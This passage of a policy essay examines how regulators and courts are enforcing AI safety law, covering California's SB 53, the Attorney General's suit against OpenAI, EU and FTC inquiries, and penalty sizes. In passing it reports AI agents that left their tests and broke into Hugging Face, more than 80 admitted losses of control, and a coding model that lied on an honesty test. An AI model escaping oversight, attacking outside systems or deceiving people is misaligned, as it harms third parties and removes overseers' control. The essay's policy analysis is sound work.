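Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such requirements could create a "moat" against smaller rivals but may be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that young companies often could not absorb the costs of compliance.

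### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. Its first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The watchdog interpreted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring, at that rating, safeguards against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

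OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's research, adds that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, companies would have less to gain from vague drafting, but no court has yet had to decide whether to do so.

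The second accusation is simpler. In May, OpenAI published a separate document to meet its legal duties, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing every new model for all four and giving it a tier from one to three in each. Each tier has its own safeguards. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

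OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. This answer is fairly good on cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating and published the result, but poor on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess.

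OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model. If OpenAI did not assess loss of control, it seems to have broken its framework, and if it did, it should have published a summary. OpenAI could still argue that its existing documents meet this requirement, and only a court can settle that.

Companies can also respond to the law by choosing easier rules. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher is a critic of the companies, but the fact that Anthropic wrote a second, less detailed document is strong evidence that companies are encouraged to make vaguer promises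 when those promises can be enforced.

The same kind of dispute arose before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and that the company argued the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Google released a much improved version of its Deep Think reasoning mode. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material improvement. The company first said that an older model's evaluations applied, then that it had done additional ones. Companies still settle such questions themselves, because no independent body has to rule on them before a release.

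Gallagher would have someone else write the rules, as in accounting, where an independent board sets the standards for company accounts and a federal regulator supervises it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for officials to choose the best standards. An independent board of experts would partly answer Ball's concern, since legislators would not have to write the technical rules.

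*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This prediction has largely proved correct. A nonprofit found the missing tiers by reading public documents, and the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying.

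### What the Attorney General has done

California Attorney General Bonta has sued OpenAI but had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Fifteen other state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to keep every record of the attack, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

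Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. On November 16 he took the company to court. His complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them securely, while ignoring evidence that its safeguards were too weak and breaking its own internal policies. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.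 The court has not yet tested either account.

These older laws suit the case better than SB 53's reporting rule because neither requires anyone to have been injured. The Unfair Competition Law can also cover breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. But the deception charge depends on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta would have less to use against a company that had published fewer assurances, which gives companies another reason to promise little.

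His office has a different source of power over OpenAI because it supervises charities, and a nonprofit foundation controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Bonta negotiated concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The concessions did not prevent the break-in nine months later. Charity supervision also cannot serve as a model for the industry, because most frontier developers have no charitable parent. Bonta is "looking very closely" at Anthropic too (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026), but has not announced a case against it.

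### Brussels, Washington and other plaintiffs

The European Commission has stronger powers than California over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the agents that had left their tests.

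The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this covers the break-ins. The exemption would be harder to claim for any model already on sale in Europe. OpenAI has said GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside an unreleased model, and the company had published a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If the lawyers are right, Europe's law has much the same weakness as California's, because both were designed mainly for models that people outside the company can use.

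European enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. A frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs models. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that these inquiries were growing just as the companies began work on the voluntary Accord. Officials have therefore not relied on the Accord alone, but the FTC had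 not announced a case against either company by early December.

California acted much faster against xAI over Grok's sexual deepfakes. On January 14, 2026, Bonta opened an investigation, and two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. On the day the investigation opened, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes. Britain's regulator was also investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, so California was not the only source of pressure. Still, xAI had faced public criticism for at least a week before it accepted a restriction this broad. Officials could point to a clear offence, with identifiable victims and images that anyone could see, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could examine its tests.

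Older laws also cover harms that safety frameworks leave out. At least eight states had sued OpenAI before Bonta did, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages people to hurt themselves or others. Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land (2026).

The most ambitious case came from Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits. On November 12 they filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of the technology. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they have lost money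 or property. A judge may also hesitate to stop an entire industry under a general consumer law when Congress has declined to act. Even if the plaintiffs lose, they may obtain internal documents if the case reaches discovery.

### Penalties and what companies can afford

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate early in 2026, earns about $38,000 a minute. The table shows how quickly it could earn enough to pay the maximum penalties.

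| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | $10,000 per violation | 16 seconds |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 4 seconds |

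If a court treated each of OpenAI's three releases without tiers as one violation of SB 53, the company would owe at most $3 million. The smaller penalties at the bottom of the table can add up to far more, because a court may count every misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. If a court found that an AI company had misled millions of users, it could impose a similar total.

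Safeguards can cost much more than fines. Monitoring has added 20% to computing costs at OpenAI. At that rate, a company that spends $5 billion a year on computing would pay another $1 billion for monitoring, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A fine that small would not persuade a company to pay for such monitoring.

Court orders and limits on sale are more serious threats. A judge who ordered OpenAI to secure its tests before running more would delay its research, and the European Commission could keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people. The power to stop a business from operating was also the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main advantage at Peach Bottom, where a closed reactor earned nothing. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to block a model.

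### Changed conduct and better information

Grok is the clearest case of legal pressure changing what a model would do, with several governments acting within days of one another. OpenAI's restructuring is another possible case, but the public cannot easily tell what the company would have done about safety without the concessions. SB 53 has changed what companies publish, but there is no public evidence that it has stopped or delayed a release.

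OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra in August and expanded its monitoring. It acted under its own framework, after a damaging break-in and before Bonta sued. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, since several attorneys general had already written to the company, but embarrassment and the need to control its models may have contributed too. The timing does not show how much each factor mattered.

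Enforcement has had a clearer effect on what people know. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to the Attorney General's office during an official investigation, and the public learned the number from the lawsuit. The missing risk tiers came to light because SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework that outsiders can compare with their conduct. But information protects people only if somebody with authority uses it. Responsible Care members fell behind even though chemical companies had to report their toxic releases throughout that period.

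California's reporting rules may also produce misleading figures. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office applies the definition of such an incident as it did to Hugging Face, the first report could show few or none for 2026, although OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times.
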